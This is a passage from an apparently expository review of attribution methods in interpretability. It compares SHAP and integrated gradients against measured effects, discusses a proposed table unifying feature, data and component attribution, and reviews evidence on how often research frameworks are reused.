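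With the neural probe, the methods could disagree, but their rankings still had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. The rankings matched the measured effects poorly. The correlation with effect size was 0.28 for both SHAP and integrated gradients, and no method predicted the direction of the effect significantly better than chance. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right about the language model.

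The identity could have told them more. Their overall score for a feature averages its SHAP values over 2,000 test sentences, so for the linear probe it equals

$$w_j(\bar x_j-\mu_j),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average in the test sentences. The background sample comes from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between the two averages is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to a coin toss. We should expect these scores to say nothing about direction, and their correlation with the measured direction was −0.05. The bare weight $w_j$ avoids this problem and reached 0.41. For single sentences, where $x_j-\mu_j$ isn't noise, SHAP did better at predicting direction than the averaged scores did.

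The study also tests the attributions against GPT-2, although they were built to explain the probe, and the two may rely on different features. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, since people usually want to know about the language model. But a poor match could be due to the probe, and the results cover only one small model and one task.

### Features, training data and components

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed to bring a third field into the same scheme. Data attribution scores each training example for its influence on a model's output. They argued that all three fields rely on the same techniques. This is part of their table:

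| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one and measure | Occlusion | Retraining without one example | Activation patching |
| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| First-order gradient | Gradient × Input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Second-order gradient | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | |
| Path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
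| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Some rows have a common formula. One training step on example $j$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the model's parameters by $-\eta\nabla L_j$. To first order, the loss on a test case then changes by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}\cdot\nabla L_j.$$

If a model has one parameter and its training and test losses have slopes of 2 and 3, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta=0.1$ lowers the test loss by about $0.1 \times 2 \times 3 = 0.6$. GradDot uses this product of slopes, and TracIn sums such products over training. Attribution patching also multiplies a gradient by a change, though the change is in an activation rather than the parameters. The methods do share a structure, but only because all three use first-order Taylor approximations.

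Other rows group methods more loosely. Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives with respect to the inputs to measure interactions between features. Influence functions use the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters to estimate how retraining would change the model. These calculations differ, even though both use Hessians. The "path" row combines a line between two inputs, the course of training and a route through a network's layers. Zhang and colleagues concede that such shared ideas are not specific algorithms.

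They offered most of the empty cells as research ideas. Researchers could apply Hessian methods to components, and other rules from game theory to data and components. The exception was learning masks over training data, which they thought infeasible because the mask would have to be learned before the model exists. They also suggested that the local approximation framework might extend to data and components, but did not prove it.

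A year later, Zhang and Wang's correction to attribution patching filled the table's Hessian cell for components. The correction fits what the table seemed to predict, but their argument starts from known errors in attribution patching and would be the same without the table. They did cite influence functions as evidence that Hessian calculations are practical in large networks, so an idea from data attribution helped their work, whether or not it reached them through a framework. The table also omits EAP-IG, which had already adapted an attribution method from inputs to components.

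Zhang and colleagues argued that unifying feature, data and component attribution can inspire new research without replacing each field's comparisons with its own competitors. They were answering the view that the fields benefit from staying apart, since feature attribution competes with models that people can understand directly, data attribution with other ways of selecting data, and component attribution with pruning. Recognising that attribution patching shared a formula with another method led directly to EAP-IG, which supports their argument in one respect. But this required an exact match between the two methods, which a table of broadly similar techniques does not provide.

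### Why researchers propose frameworks

The best count of what happens to frameworks comes from another field, human–computer interaction. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Frameworks in HCI* (Fang, Yatani and Hornbæk, 2026) reviewed a decade of papers from CHI, the field's leading conference. It found 615 in which the word "framework" was prominent and classified each paper by what it mainly did.

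| Main activity | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Create a framework | 336 | 54.6% |
| Use one | 152 | 24.7% |
| Mention one | 55 | 8.9% |
| Adapt one | 44 | 7.2% |
| Validate one | 24 | 3.9% |
| Review the use of frameworks | 4 | 0.7% |

The number of such papers rose from 27 in 2015 to 139 in 2024, and their share of all papers at the conference roughly doubled. The most popular framework, a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, appeared in only seven of the 615 papers. Of the 24 validation papers, 11 shared an author with the framework they tested. Only two papers had a section on how to use the framework they proposed.

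These figures somewhat overstate the imbalance. The study classed a paper that created one framework and used another as creating a framework, and it left out papers that used a framework without giving the word "framework" much prominence. Fang and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may favour novel contributions, so the published papers may not represent what researchers write. The study did not count citations.

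This evidence is only suggestive for interpretability, where a framework often includes a theorem that anyone can check. A low rate of validation matters less for a proof than for a set of design principles. But the incentive to publish something new is probably similar. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a related pressure on NLP researchers, who adopted the label "mechanistic" partly because students and funders were looking for it. Casper and his co-authors had also speculated that without benchmarks, researchers have little reason to combine existing methods.

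Citations would be a poor measure of reuse. A paper can cite a framework for just one proof, as the FastSHAP paper cited *Explaining by Removing*. The 2025 proposal for unified attribution discusses Han and colleagues' local approximation framework at length, but Han and Lakkaraju worked on both. A better measure would be how often other researchers use a framework to build or test something. *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, for example, used the link between EAP and input attribution to develop EAP-IG.
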